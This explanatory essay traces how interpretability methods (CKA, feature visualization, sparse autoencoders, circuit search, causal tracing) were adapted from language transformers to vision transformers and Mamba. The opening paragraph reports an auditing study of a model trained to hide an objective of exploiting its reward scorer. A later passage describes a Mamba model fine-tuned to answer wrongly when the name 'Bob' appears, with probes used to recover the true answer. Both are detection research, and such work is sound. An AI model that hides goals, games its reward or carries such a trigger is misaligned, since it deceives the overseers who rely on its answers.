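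An experiment Anthropic published in March 2025 comes closer to such a success. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, probing the model's behaviour and searching its training data. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. Because that team lacked the training data as well as the sparse autoencoders, the experiment can't show how much the autoencoders contributed.

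## 2020 to 2026: vision transformers

Language transformers differ from convolutional image networks in both subject matter and architecture. Vision transformers changed only the architecture, since researchers trained them on the same kinds of photographs as convolutional networks, often with the same 1,000 ImageNet categories.

Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced the vision transformer (ViT) in October 2020, 40 months after the original transformer for language. A ViT cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch's pixels into a vector with a learned matrix, and adds a vector for the patch's position. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, or 49 patches of 32 by 32. One extra vector, the CLS token, starts out the same for every image and gathers information from the patches through attention. After the last layer, another matrix, called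 the classification head, converts the CLS token into a score for each category. The layers in between work almost exactly as they do in a language model.

The ViT has no exact adoption date. In August 2021, *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) still described convolutional networks as the standard model for images. Sixteen months later, *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) described ViTs as quickly becoming the standard. Adoption therefore came within about two years of the ViT's publication, so the choice of starting date matters far less than it does for convolutional networks. Convolutional networks also remained in use. In August 2026, *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) described both designs as the dominant ones of the past decade, but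 added that ViTs now dominate the field. Some newer models, such as MobileViT, combine convolution with attention.

### How the two architectures differ inside

Researchers began inspecting vision transformers in the original ViT paper, which reported how far across the image each attention head attends. In 2021 Hila Chefer and colleagues added relevance maps, which mark the parts of an image that matter for a prediction, much like the saliency maps made for convolutional networks.

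Raghu and colleagues compared whole layers of ViTs with layers of ResNets, which are convolutional networks with skip connections. Two layers can have different numbers of neurons, so nobody can match them neuron by neuron. The researchers instead recorded, for each layer, how similar its activations were for every pair of images, and then compared these tables of similarities. If K and L are the tables for two layers, after centring, their measure is

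CKA = (K·L) / √((K·K)(L·L))

where K·L multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. Two layers that find the same images alike score 1.

Early and late layers had quite different representations in ResNets but much more similar ones in ViTs. The lower half of a ResNet's layers corresponded to roughly the first quarter of a ViT's, so the ResNet needed more layers to compute similar representations. Attention explains part of this difference. On average over 5,000 images, some heads in a ViT's lowest layers attended to nearby patches and others to the whole image, whereas an early convolutional layer can only combine nearby pixels. The first-layer heads that attended locally produced the features most similar to those in a ResNet's early layers.

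The ViTs learned those local heads during training. When Raghu and colleagues trained the larger ViTs on ImageNet alone, without first pretraining them on a much larger set of images, the lowest layers didn't learn to attend locally and the models performed much worse.

Skip connections explain much of the similarity between a vision transformer's early and late layers. When Raghu and colleagues trained vision transformers with the skip connections removed from a single block, the layers before that block no longer resembled the layers after it. Removing them from a middle block also reduced performance by 4%.

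CKA can miss changes that matter for interpretability, because rotating a layer's activations doesn't change the score. AlexNet's layer would score as identical before and after the rotation by Bau and colleagues, even though far fewer concepts had a matching unit afterwards. The CKA comparison therefore shows that ViTs organise information differently, but not whether their neurons are harder to interpret.

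### Pictures of what neurons respond to

In October 2022, 24 months after the ViT paper, Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2022), in *Vision Transformer Visualization*, presented a method for displaying the information in a ViT's neurons and patch vectors. Ghiasi and colleagues followed in December with the approach from *Feature Visualization*. For entry i in layer l, they looked for the image x that maximises

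Σₖ [ Σₚ aₗ,ₚ,ᵢ(Tₖ(x)) − λ·TV(Tₖ(x)) ]

Here a is the activation at patch p, each Tₖ is a random change to the image (a small shift, a colour change or added noise), and TV penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels.

Feature visualization failed on the keys, queries and values of the attention layers. The images were full of fine, meaningless patterns, and those for early layers looked much like those for deep ones. The method worked on the neurons inside the MLP layers, which Ghiasi and colleagues confirmed on 38 models. They suggested that the attention vectors represent too many concepts with only 768 numbers, while the MLP layer can spread them over 3,072 neurons. Elhage and colleagues' argument about preferred axes offers another explanation. MLP neurons pass through a function that acts on each one separately, and keys, queries and values don't. Because the MLP layer differs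 in both its width and this function, the experiment doesn't show which of the two matters.

The pictures resembled those from convolutional networks, with edges and textures in early layers and whole objects in late ones. Each neuron's activations, one per image patch, still formed a usable spatial map. For a photograph of a lizard on a gravel road, one fifth-layer neuron was active on nearly all the gravel patches and inactive on the lizard. The architecture does not guarantee that a neuron's activation at a patch reflects what is in that patch, since attention can bring in information from anywhere in the image.

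Ghiasi and colleagues found two larger differences. ViTs outperformed convolutional networks when the researchers masked the main object and left only the background, and they depended less on fine texture. Neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions, also responded to more abstract concepts. One neuron responded to many scenes related to music, and another responded to images related to death.

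Ghiasi and colleagues also disputed Raghu and colleagues' conclusion that patches keep information about their location even at the end of the network. They applied the classification head, which had been trained only on the CLS token, to single patches from the last layer of a ViT. It chose the right category 75.75% of the time on average, compared with 84.20% for the CLS token. They concluded that the last layer spreads roughly the same information over every patch. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because a vector can encode both the category of the whole image and the patch's location.

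In a further test, Ghiasi and colleagues stopped the patches and the CLS token from exchanging information until the last layer. Without retraining, the model still classified 78.61% of images correctly. The CLS token therefore collects most of its useful information in the last layer.

### Tests on people, blank tokens and CLIP's heads

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (July 2023) tested how well people could interpret nine vision models using the two most common methods of mechanistic interpretability. Neither larger models nor larger training sets improved interpretability, and the latest models appeared even less interpretable than older architectures. Because the nine models differed in many ways, the experiment can't show how much of the decline came from the transformer design itself. But the result counts against the hope that better models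 would become easier to understand without further work.

Changing a model can make interpretability tools work better. In 2023 Timothée Darcet and colleagues added blank tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image to a ViT's input. Joseph's *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (2024) reports that this dramatically improved the model's attention maps. One likely reason is that, without registers, some patches store information about the whole image, so attention to them is a misleading guide to what those patches show. Joseph listed how patches in CLIP's upper layers come to store such information as an open problem.

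In work that Joseph dates to 2024, Yossi Gandelsman, Alexei Efros and Jacob Steinhardt split CLIP's image vector into contributions from layers, heads and positions in the image. They could do this because the vector comes from a residual stream and is therefore a sum. They replaced components with their average values to find the layers with the largest direct effects. Some heads specialised in a property such as colour, shape or location, and removing heads that responded to misleading cues changed the model's behaviour. Splitting the sum by position outlined objects more accurately than earlier methods that also used no labelled outlines. Elhage and colleagues had already applied the same reasoning to language models, and it needed little change to work on CLIP.

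### Why methods from language models needed changes

Other methods relied on properties of text that images lack. The logit lens needs a fixed vocabulary, and image patches have none. In Joseph's example, a yellow patch on a goldfinch could stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal".

She used the 1,000 ImageNet categories as a substitute vocabulary, applying the classification head to every patch at every layer and showing each prediction as an emoji. In a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, the final layer labelled the cat patches as cat and the toilet patches as toilet, although the model had been trained only to give one label for the whole image. The model first identified the cat as a dog and corrected this one block later. The substitute vocabulary also produced errors, such as labelling the middle of a green apple as a bagel. Predictions from early layers were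 poor, perhaps because those layers encode information differently from the last one.

The cat and the toilet fit badly with Ghiasi and colleagues' claim that all patches end up with roughly the same information. However, most ImageNet photographs have one main subject, so a head that labels each patch by its own content would often give the right answer for the whole image too. Joseph showed too few examples to settle the question.

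ViTs also often lack a next-token score to trace back, because many predict a category, CLIP produces a vector to compare with captions, and other models learn without labels. Attention in a standard ViT runs in both directions, whereas a token in a language model can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Induction heads rely on what came after an earlier token, but "after" has no clear meaning in an image, and Joseph left open whether ViTs have anything equivalent.

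Smaller patches also create a practical problem, because going from 32-pixel to 16-pixel patches multiplies the number of patches by 4 and the number of pairs attention compares by 16. Joseph's viewer for attention maps could handle only the larger patches.

Activation patching raises the hardest problem. A researcher can swap one name for another in a sentence, but a zebra in an image covers many patches, and hiding them behind a grey square creates an image unlike any in the training data. The network may then respond to the square as well as to the missing zebra.

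Patching can still work in an easy case. Joseph found one head in a late layer of a ViT where replacing the activation at the CLS token changed the prediction from tabby cat to Border collie. She hadn't yet tested whether the head does the same for other pictures of cats and dogs.

### Prisma and the number of active features

Joseph's post also introduced Prisma, a public library for studying ViTs. She modelled it on TransformerLens, a library for language models that Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom had released in 2022. In April 2025, 54 months after the ViT paper, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) described a fuller version in *Prisma*. It supported more than 75 image and video models. They also released small ViTs of one to four layers for controlled experiments, and more than 80 trained sparse autoencoders covering every layer of one CLIP model and one DINO model (DINO learns from images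 without labels). They knew of no other open toolkit made specifically for mechanistic interpretability of vision models.

Joseph and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders for CLIP-B/32, a version of CLIP with 32-pixel patches, needed about 500 or more active features per patch to explain a share of the variance that those for GPT-2 small explain with between 12 and 74 per token. Limiting the CLIP autoencoders to 64 or 128 active features per patch left features that still responded to several unrelated things. If hundreds of features really are active in every patch, an explanation that lists them will be too long to use.

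Joseph and colleagues offered four possible reasons for the difference:

- Images may simply contain more information per patch than text does per token.
- A patch covers a larger share of the input. CLIP-B/32 divides an image into about 50 patches, while GPT-2 reads up to 1,024 tokens.
- The CLS token and the patches have different statistics, because the CLS token summarises the whole image.
- The training methods came from work on language, and methods designed for images might find sparser features.

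The second reason could account for most of the gap. An image with about 50 patches and 500 active features per patch has about 25,000 active features in total. A full GPT-2 input of 1,024 tokens, with 12 to 74 per token, has roughly 12,000 to 76,000, a range that includes the image total.

The figure of 500 also depends on how strongly training penalises active features. In the autoencoders for CLIP's patches, most layers had about 750 to 1,000 active features and explained 99% of the variance. One layer, with a much stronger penalty, had 89 but explained only 72%. Nobody has established which setting comes closest to the model's own features.

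Joseph and colleagues also found that replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction sometimes slightly improved the model's classification. In one layer of DINO, the loss fell from 1.885 to 1.869. They suggested that the autoencoder removes noise but did not test this explanation. Several of their other autoencoders did not show the effect.

### Features and circuits in ViTs

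Later in 2025, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* became the first study to label features in every layer. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on a standard ViT, CLIP and DINOv2, a later version of DINO, and labelled about 6,600 features by hand. They and 16 people from outside the field also rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. Both groups found the features easier to interpret in every layer, though less so in the middle layers, where some features represented things like the gap between two objects. Sparse autoencoders therefore recover some of the interpretability that the 2023 experiment found lacking, provided that researchers study features instead of neurons.

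Many of the features had counterparts in InceptionV1, such as curve detectors that each responded to different angles and together covered the full range. Other features came from the new design. For example, one early feature responded to an L-shaped corner only when the corner fell inside a single patch.

The researchers then looked for circuits. Patching every connection in a model with hundreds of patches would take too long, so they averaged each feature over all patches and estimated the effect of an earlier feature u on a later feature d with gradients:

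importance(u → d) = (∂m/∂d)·(∂d/∂u)·(u − u′)

Here m is the score of the category in question and u′ is the median activation of u over the dataset. Starting from the last layer, they kept the most important features and worked backwards. To check a circuit C, they compared its score with that of the full model G and of an empty circuit ∅:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

| Circuit built from | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
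|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Selected features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

In one vision transformer circuit, features for colour contrast combine into a line detector, lines into a simple curve detector, and lines and curves into a detector for the upper half of a round shape. The curve circuits of InceptionV1 follow the same sequence, despite its very different architecture. In another circuit, the model relied on graffiti to recognise freight cars. Removing such misleading features in seven categories made the model better at distinguishing pictures of the misleading cue alone, such as graffiti, from pictures containing the real object, and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.1 points.

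The resemblance to InceptionV1 is good evidence that both architectures build curves from lines, but the account is much less complete than the one in *Curve Circuits*. The newer account skips the attention and MLP layers, so it can show that a line feature contributes to a curve feature but not how. Like attribution graphs, the circuits can also include unexplained error terms.

In April 2026, 66 months after the ViT paper, *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues) traced the connections between heads and MLP layers. Earlier work on ViTs had identified important neurons or features, and Żukowska and colleagues described theirs as the first to find circuits made of connections. They adapted a method Arthur Conmy and colleagues published for language models in April 2023. Their version replaces the signal along each connection in turn with the signal from a corrupted input,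 and discards the connection if the score of the correct category hardly changes.

The corrupted inputs were images in which software had replaced the object with a plausible background. A zebra on grass, for example, became a picture of grass, with no grey square that the network might react to. A ViT with fewer than 10% of its connections still classified images of the chosen category almost perfectly. The best competing method needed about ten times as many connections.

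The researchers measured accuracy only on images from the chosen category, so a circuit that labeled every picture "zebra" would pass this test. Żukowska and colleagues also chose corrupted images with the same background as the originals, so that their circuits would track objects. The search therefore misses background pathways. But Ghiasi and colleagues had found that ViTs make good use of backgrounds, so the circuits leave out something the models rely on.

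Żukowska and colleagues' experiments with misleading text are more convincing. CLIP often names the word written on a photograph instead of the object in it. They found circuits for this error and suppressed the signal along them. For large text, the error rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on normal images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. For text around the border, accuracy on normal images fell further, from 57.1% to 49.9%. Random circuits of the same size didn't produce the same pattern, so the circuits they found must contain much of what causes the error.

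Circuits found for the same category in different runs shared between 60% and 80% of their combined connections. Żukowska and colleagues took this partial overlap as a sign that the model has several ways of doing the same thing, as GPT-2 small does with its backup heads. Some of the variation could also come from the search, which starts from a different sample of images each time.

### Whether older explanation methods carried over

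Most people who want an explanation of an image classifier still use attribution methods, which produce a heat map of the pixels behind a prediction. Researchers developed most of these methods for convolutional networks. In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 of these methods on a ResNet and seven transformer-based models, using the same 1,000 images.

Grad-CAM, one of the most popular, shows why a change of architecture can matter. It takes the feature maps Aᵏ from a late layer and adds them up, with each map weighted by the average effect of its values on the category's score F:

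heat map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ·Aᵏ), where αₖ = average over positions of ∂F/∂Aᵏ

The method assumes that each position in the feature map still describes the corresponding part of the image. The hottest point lay inside a box around the object 98% of the time on the ResNet and 93% of the time on a standard ViT. On the larger of two EfficientViT models, which use a form of attention that needs less computation, it did so only 55% of the time, compared with 61% for a random point. Nishankar and colleagues found that the activations in EfficientViT's last layer are spread much more evenly over the image, so the map no longer shows where the object is.

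A refinement called Grad-CAM++ scored 97% on the ResNet but only 49% on the standard ViT. It divides by a sum of higher-order derivatives, and Nishankar and colleagues argued that attention across the whole image can bring that sum close to zero, which makes the result unstable.

The average correlation between the rankings of methods on different models was 0.35, where 1 would mean the same ranking for every model. Between the ResNet and the larger EfficientViT, it was only 0.17. The method that did best on convolutional networks would therefore often be a bad choice for a newer model. The models ranged from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so size may explain some of the differences.

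The box test also inflates the methods' scores, because a box around the object often fills most of the picture. With exact outlines instead of boxes, no method placed more than 60% of its heat on the object. Both tests reward maps for highlighting the object, so if a ViT recognises a freight car by its surroundings, an accurate map would score low. Faithfulness correlation, a standard measure of whether the maps reflect what the model uses, couldn't distinguish between the methods at all.

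Two of the 13 methods were designed around attention, and they worked on only one of the eight models, the standard ViT. The other transformers use different kinds of attention or mix it with convolution. Some interpretability tools had therefore fallen behind again, even within the ViT family.

### Whether vision needed a separate effort

Joseph argued in 2024 that interpretability research on images was crucial for safety, because leading AI models had begun to process images as well as text and this research lagged behind. One commenter on her post objected that mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything useful in any field, and compared her argument to insisting that research on fusion power plants cover many countries when nobody has shown that such plants can work. The commenter saw no reason why a method that solved the problem for language would fail for images, and considered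 the work a reasonable way to diversify but not urgent. Joseph mostly agreed and said the objection might change how she presented the project.

Another commenter said images were also worth studying because some discoveries might be easier to make there. Image models are much smaller than language models of comparable ability. For some of them, such as models that compress and reconstruct a picture, researchers also know the exact correct output. And people already have names for the parts of language, which may tempt researchers to look only for concepts they know. Joseph went further and suggested that language could be the special case, since people have already divided the world into the words a language model learns from.

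So far, the evidence mostly supports the first commenter about methods. The work on ViTs described here borrowed mainly from language research, including the logit lens, activation patching, sparse autoencoders and automated circuit search. None of these methods carried over unchanged, and researchers had to find a substitute for the vocabulary, build a library, train new autoencoders and create realistic images with the object removed. *Prisma* went too far in calling for specialised tools "rather than adapting existing language interpretability libraries", since its own toolkit keeps TransformerLens's naming and programming conventions.

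| Milestone | Work on ViTs | Months from October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| First inspection tool | Attention distances in the original paper; images of neurons by Nguyen and colleagues | 0; 24 |
| First causal test | Raghu and colleagues, with retraining; Ghiasi and colleagues, without | 10; 26 |
| First worked-out circuit | *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, between features; Żukowska and colleagues, between components | 51 to 62; 66 |
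| First method run on a production model | Ghiasi and colleagues, on CLIP | 26 |
| First shared toolkit | Prisma, first version; Joseph and colleagues, with autoencoders | about 41; 54 |

The dates for circuit work are debatable. Achyuta Rajaram and colleagues published an automatic method for finding visual circuits in April 2024, 42 months after the vision transformer was introduced, but later papers disagree about whether it counts as work on transformers or convolutional networks.

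Circuits took about as long to find in ViTs as in language transformers, where the first account came after 54 months and the first account of a natural behaviour in a public model came after 65. From late 2021 onwards, ViT researchers could borrow methods that language-model researchers had needed to invent, but three years still passed between the automated circuit search by Conmy and colleagues and a version of it for images.

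## 2023 to 2026: how fast tools reached state-space models and other designs

The vision transformer kept attention, so it was an easier test than state-space models of whether researchers have to rebuild their tools after each change of architecture. State-space models carry information forward in a fixed-size state, and Mamba, the best known of them, has neither attention heads nor separate MLP layers. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, December 2023) introduced the design and reported that a version with about 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size. Mamba therefore looked like a possible successor to the transformer, and by the end of April 2024 three groups had adapted interpretability tools to it.

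### How Mamba carries information forward

A transformer stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so each new token takes more work as the text grows. Mamba replaces this record with a state whose size never changes. Each channel (one of the numbers in a layer's internal vector) has its own state h, a list of N numbers, which the model updates at every token t:

hₜ = Āₜ·hₜ₋₁ + B̄ₜ·xₜ

yₜ = Cₜ·hₜ

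Here xₜ is the channel's input and yₜ is its output. Āₜ sets how much of the old state survives, B̄ₜ sets how the new token changes it, and Cₜ sets what the layer reads from it. Earlier state-space models used the same three quantities for every token. Gu and Dao made them depend on the token, partly through a step size Δₜ:

Āₜ = exp(Δₜ·A)

A is learned during training and then stays fixed. If A is −1, a token with a step size of 0.1 preserves 90% of the state, while one with a step size of 2 preserves only 14%. B̄ₜ also grows with the step size, so one token can leave the state almost unchanged while another overwrites most of it.

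Each Mamba block also contains a short convolution over neighbouring tokens and a gate that scales the result. Like a transformer layer, the block then adds its output to a residual stream, and several interpretability tools need little more than this stream to work.

### The attention hidden in the recurrence

In March 2024, three months after Mamba's publication, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, showed that the state update can be rewritten as a form of attention. Starting from an empty state, the first three steps are

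h₁ = B̄₁x₁

h₂ = Ā₂B̄₁x₁ + B̄₂x₂

h₃ = Ā₃Ā₂B̄₁x₁ + Ā₃B̄₂x₂ + B̄₃x₃

The output y₃ is C₃h₃, so the first token contributes to it with a weight of C₃Ā₃Ā₂B̄₁. In general,

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ·xⱼ, where αᵢⱼ = Cᵢ·(Āᵢ·…·Āⱼ₊₁)·B̄ⱼ and j runs from 1 to i

An attention head's output is also a sum over positions with weights that depend on the text. Cᵢ acts roughly like a query and B̄ⱼ like a key. Researchers could therefore draw attention maps for a model without attention heads.

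The resemblance is incomplete. Mamba has no softmax, so its weights can be negative and needn't add up to 1. The product in the middle also depends on every token between j and i. In the example with A = −1, a single intervening token with a step size of 2 cuts the weight of every earlier token to 14% of what it would otherwise be. In a transformer, the tokens in between affect the weight through the softmax, but they don't enter the score that compares the query with the key.

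Mamba also has far more of these maps. The smallest Vision Mamba, an image version, has 384 channels per layer, while a ViT of similar size has three attention heads. Each channel has one map for each of the 16 numbers in its state, so Vision Mamba has 2,048 times as many maps per layer. Ali and colleagues averaged the maps over channels before using them, which made them manageable but lost the kind of detail that let Clark and colleagues find a single BERT head for direct objects.

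To test the averaged maps, they adapted two methods that researchers had designed for transformers and measured how well each map separated the object in an ImageNet photograph from its background:

| Method | Vision Mamba, pixels correct | ViT, pixels correct |
|---|---|---|
| Attention maps averaged over layers | 67.6% | 59.7% |
| Attention maps multiplied through the layers | 71.0% | 66.8% |
| Attention combined with gradients | 74.7% | 79.3% |

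A second test blacked out patches in order of relevance and tracked the model's accuracy. If a map is good, removing the least relevant patches first should do little harm. The ViT kept more of its accuracy than Mamba with all three methods, scoring 48.1% to Mamba's 39.6% with the method that uses gradients. Ali and colleagues suggested that Mamba may be more sensitive to black patches, and they warned against using such scores to rank architectures. The results show that the maps contain usable information about where the object is, but the maps, like ordinary attention maps, can't show what caused the prediction.

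The position of the CLS token, which collects information for the classification, also affected the maps. Averaged over the test images, the patches nearest the token in the sequence had the most influence, whether it was in the middle or at the end. One would expect this from a state that fades with distance, and it means that a patch may look bright partly because it is near the token in the sequence.

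Mabrok and Zafari ran into a similar problem in *X-VMamba* (November 2025) when they tried to build a tool for state-space models from scratch. They used control theory, where state-space models originated, to measure how strongly each image patch could influence the final state. The heat maps were brightest in the corners of the images, where the model's scans of the patches end. Their formula multiplied many values of Ā, and such products shrink quickly. If each step preserves 90% of the state, less than 0.003% remains after 100 steps.

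Their revised score measures a patch's effect on the average of all the outputs, which is the classifier's input. Apart from a direct term, the score amounts to the sum of the sizes of the weights in one column of Ali and colleagues' matrix, so the new tool is closer to hidden attention than one would expect from its origins. Mabrok and Zafari claimed that a high score necessarily implies a large influence on the output. That can hold for a single layer at most, because later layers may cancel the patch's contribution. They raised the same objection to attention maps.

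A third method for producing heat maps, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards from the output score, dividing it among the inputs of each layer in turn. Voita and colleagues had already borrowed it from work on image classifiers and applied it to transformers. In 2024 Rezaei Jafari and colleagues adapted it to Mamba under the name MambaLRP.

Other researchers have since used MambaLRP as a standard tool. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, October 2026) compared MambaLRP's maps of Vision Mamba with recordings of where people looked, and made the same comparison for convolutional networks and ViTs. Mamba's maps agreed well with human gaze on chest X-rays. On natural images they covered much the same area as the gaze recordings, but the brightness within that area had almost no correlation with how long people looked. Each architecture had its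 own attribution method, so the method may account for some of the difference between architectures. A map that disagrees with human gaze could also still describe the model accurately, because a model doesn't have to rely on the parts of an image that people look at.

### Tracing and editing facts

The first tests that changed Mamba's internal activations came in April 2024, four months after Mamba's release. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) repeated the causal tracing that Meng and colleagues had used on GPT-2 XL. They ran it on Mamba-2.8b, the largest Mamba language model then available, and on Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size.

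Given "Michael Jordan professionally played", the model predicts "basketball". Sharma and colleagues replaced the name with "Pelé", so that the model predicted "soccer", and then restored one activation at a time from the original run:

effect = (P(basketball, restored) − P(basketball, Pelé)) / (P(basketball, original) − P(basketball, Pelé))

An effect of 1 means a single activation fully restores the original answer. Swapping names also avoids the earlier method's random noise, which can put a network into states that never occur in ordinary use.

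Over 400 facts, the pattern resembled the one in transformers. Up to about layer 46, restoring the residual stream helped only at the last token of the subject's name. After that it helped at the end of the prompt, where the effect jumped to 1. The outputs of the state-space component mattered mainly at the end, as attention outputs do in GPT models. But nothing in Mamba corresponded to the MLP layers in those models, whose outputs matter at the subject's name and not at the end. When the researchers blocked one path at a time, the matrix that writes a block's output to the residual stream was the most important at both positions. Mamba therefore seems to divide the work between early and late layers, but not between two kinds of component as a transformer does.

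ROME, a method for editing facts, was designed for MLP layers, so using it on Mamba meant choosing which matrix to change. The method needs only a matrix that turns a key vector into a value vector, and a Mamba block has three candidates: one feeding the state-space path, one feeding the gate and one writing the output. Sharma and colleagues tested all three in every layer on 2,000 false facts. Each gave good results over a range of early and middle layers. After about layer 43, edits to the gate and output matrices carried over less well to rephrased prompts. Edits to the matrix feeding the state-space path carried over poorly in the earliest layers.

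Edits succeed in so many places, as in GPT-2, that their success is weak evidence of where the model stores a fact. The doubt about whether ROME changes knowledge or only an association between words also applies here.

Sharma and colleagues concluded, with some qualifications, that methods for transformers also work on Mamba. The main difficulty was blocking attention between chosen positions. In a transformer, a researcher can set the attention weight Aᵢⱼ to zero to stop position i from reading position j. Mamba has mixed all the earlier tokens into one state by the time it reaches position i, so there is no separate connection to cut.

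### Lenses, steering vectors and circuits

In the same month, *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tried three other methods on Mamba and on RWKV, another recurrent design. All three methods dated from 2023, so they were only slightly older than Mamba.

The tuned lens, a refinement of the logit lens, needed almost no adaptation because it relies on the residual stream. As in transformers, it predicted better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. In Mamba's first layers, the lens shows the input token instead of a guess at the next one. This happens because Mamba uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score possible next tokens, not because of its recurrence.

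Steering vectors worked less well. To make one, a researcher averages the residual stream over answers that show some behaviour, subtracts the average over answers that don't, and adds the difference while the model runs:

v = mean(h, behaviour) − mean(h, no behaviour)

Paulo and colleagues had expected recurrent models to be easier to steer, because all their information about earlier tokens passes through a compact state. But steering shifted the probability of a behaviour by at most 15 percentage points in Mamba, compared with 20 in a transformer trained on the same data. Sycophancy didn't change much in either model. For some behaviours, RWKV also responded less than Llama 2, though more consistently across layers.

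They then applied the same subtraction to the recurrent state, which a transformer doesn't have. Adding a vector computed from "Use French" and "Write in English" to RWKV's state once, before its reply, made the model tell its story about dogs in French. Steering both the state and the residual stream worked only slightly better than steering just one, perhaps because changing the residual stream already changes the state.

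The third experiment tested whether probes could recover the correct answer from a model trained to give a wrong one. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained linear probes on easy questions that mentioned "Alice", which the model answered correctly. On hard questions with "Bob", these probes still tended to identify the correct answer, scoring above 70%, where 50% is chance. Results for the transformer were similar.

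Circuit analysis reached Mamba later in 2024, when Ensign and Garriga-Alonso adapted the indirect-object analysis to it. They also adapted edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection without a separate model run for each one. This work came at most 12 months after Mamba's publication. The corresponding circuit in GPT-2 small came 65 months after the transformer paper, but Wang and colleagues first had to choose the task and develop path patching.

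### What the 2026 studies found

In February 2026, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues complained in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* that two years of interpretability work on Mamba had produced few practical results, and they tried to remedy this. They looked for a layer where information seemed to pass through a narrow part of the network, selected the dimensions that varied most with the step size Δ, and multiplied their activations by 5 or 2. Performance rose by an average of 8.27% across seven state-space models and six benchmarks, without task-specific tuning. On a test of finding one fact in a long text, Mamba's score rose from 84% to 92%.

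The gain is useful whatever its cause, but the evidence for the bottleneck explanation is weak. The selection covered 668 of Mamba's 768 dimensions (87%), which is too many to be a narrow bottleneck, and much of the improvement may come from amplifying the layer as a whole. Mohan and colleagues also built a modified Mamba without the supposed bottleneck, and it did better on long texts. But they changed seven things at once, including adding some attention, so the result can't show that removing the bottleneck caused the improvement.

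In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (June 2026) examined the more basic assumption that the units responding most strongly to an input are the ones that cause the model's behavior on it. They studied the "state sink", Mamba's tendency to take large steps Δ at boundaries such as a line break or the marker that opens a text. BERT's attention to separators is a rough parallel.

In the original Mamba, the assumption held. Jiang and Zhang disabled the channels whose step size responded specifically to the opening marker. In the smallest model, this raised the loss on the first few tokens by 3.76 nats more than disabling the same number of random channels. A rise of that size divides the typical probability of the correct token by about 43.

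Using step sizes to find important heads failed in Mamba-2, a 2024 revision that groups channels into heads with a shared step size. Disabling the heads selected this way still did great damage, but so did disabling another set of the most active heads, only 13 of whose 254 members were also in the first set. A third group, containing about a third of all heads in the larger model, responded almost identically to the opening marker and to line breaks, yet disabling it had different effects. Changing the step sizes changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing the same heads' output changed it by between 1.5 and 7.3 nats.

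Jiang and Zhang concluded that such a search finds a circuit but not the only one. The two sets could also be parts of a single larger circuit that fails when either is missing, since disabling a component shows that the model relies on it but not that the component is enough on its own. Either way, someone who stopped after the first search would have misunderstood the mechanism. The change from Mamba to Mamba-2 was small compared with the change from transformers to Mamba, yet it made a working method unreliable.

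Sparse autoencoders supplied the boldest claim of the year. In September 2026 Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, compared features from the middle layers of Mamba-130m and the transformer Pythia-70m on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. For each Mamba feature m, they looked for the Pythia feature p that was active on the most similar set of tokens:

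J(m, p) = (tokens where both are active) / (tokens where at least one is active)

They reported that 99.98% of Mamba's features had a close counterpart in Pythia, counting any score above 0.35 as close. The highest score for any pair was 0.41. If two features are active equally often, a score of 0.41 means that each is active on about 58% of the tokens where the other is, so even the best match was loose.

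Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledged that they chose the cut-off from their own data and had no baseline for unrelated features. Two independent features that are each active on a fraction q of the tokens have an expected score of about q/(2 − q). This is only 0.005 when q is 1%, but 0.35 when q is 52%, which is enough to count as a close match by chance. Without knowing how often the features were active, nobody can tell which case applies. Nagaraj and colleagues also cited another comparison of Mamba and Pythia, which used correlations between activation strengths and found broad similarity. The general conclusion may therefore be right, even though the 99.98% is not good evidence for it.

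The same study proposed that Mamba's limited state forces it to pack unrelated things into one feature. In its example, one Mamba feature responded to times in tables, slashes in web addresses, hyphens in school grades and capital letters in foreign words, while the matching Pythia feature responded only to the times. But Pythia's dictionary had 32,768 features and Mamba's had 12,288. A smaller dictionary has to cover the same material with fewer features, so the mixing could come from the autoencoder rather than Mamba.

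### Mixtures of experts, diffusion and hidden reasoning

Other new designs keep most of the transformer and change one part, which can still upset a method that depends on that part. Many current language models replace each MLP layer with a mixture of experts, a set of smaller MLPs from which a router picks a few for each token:

output = Σ over chosen experts e of gₑ(x)·MLPₑ(x)

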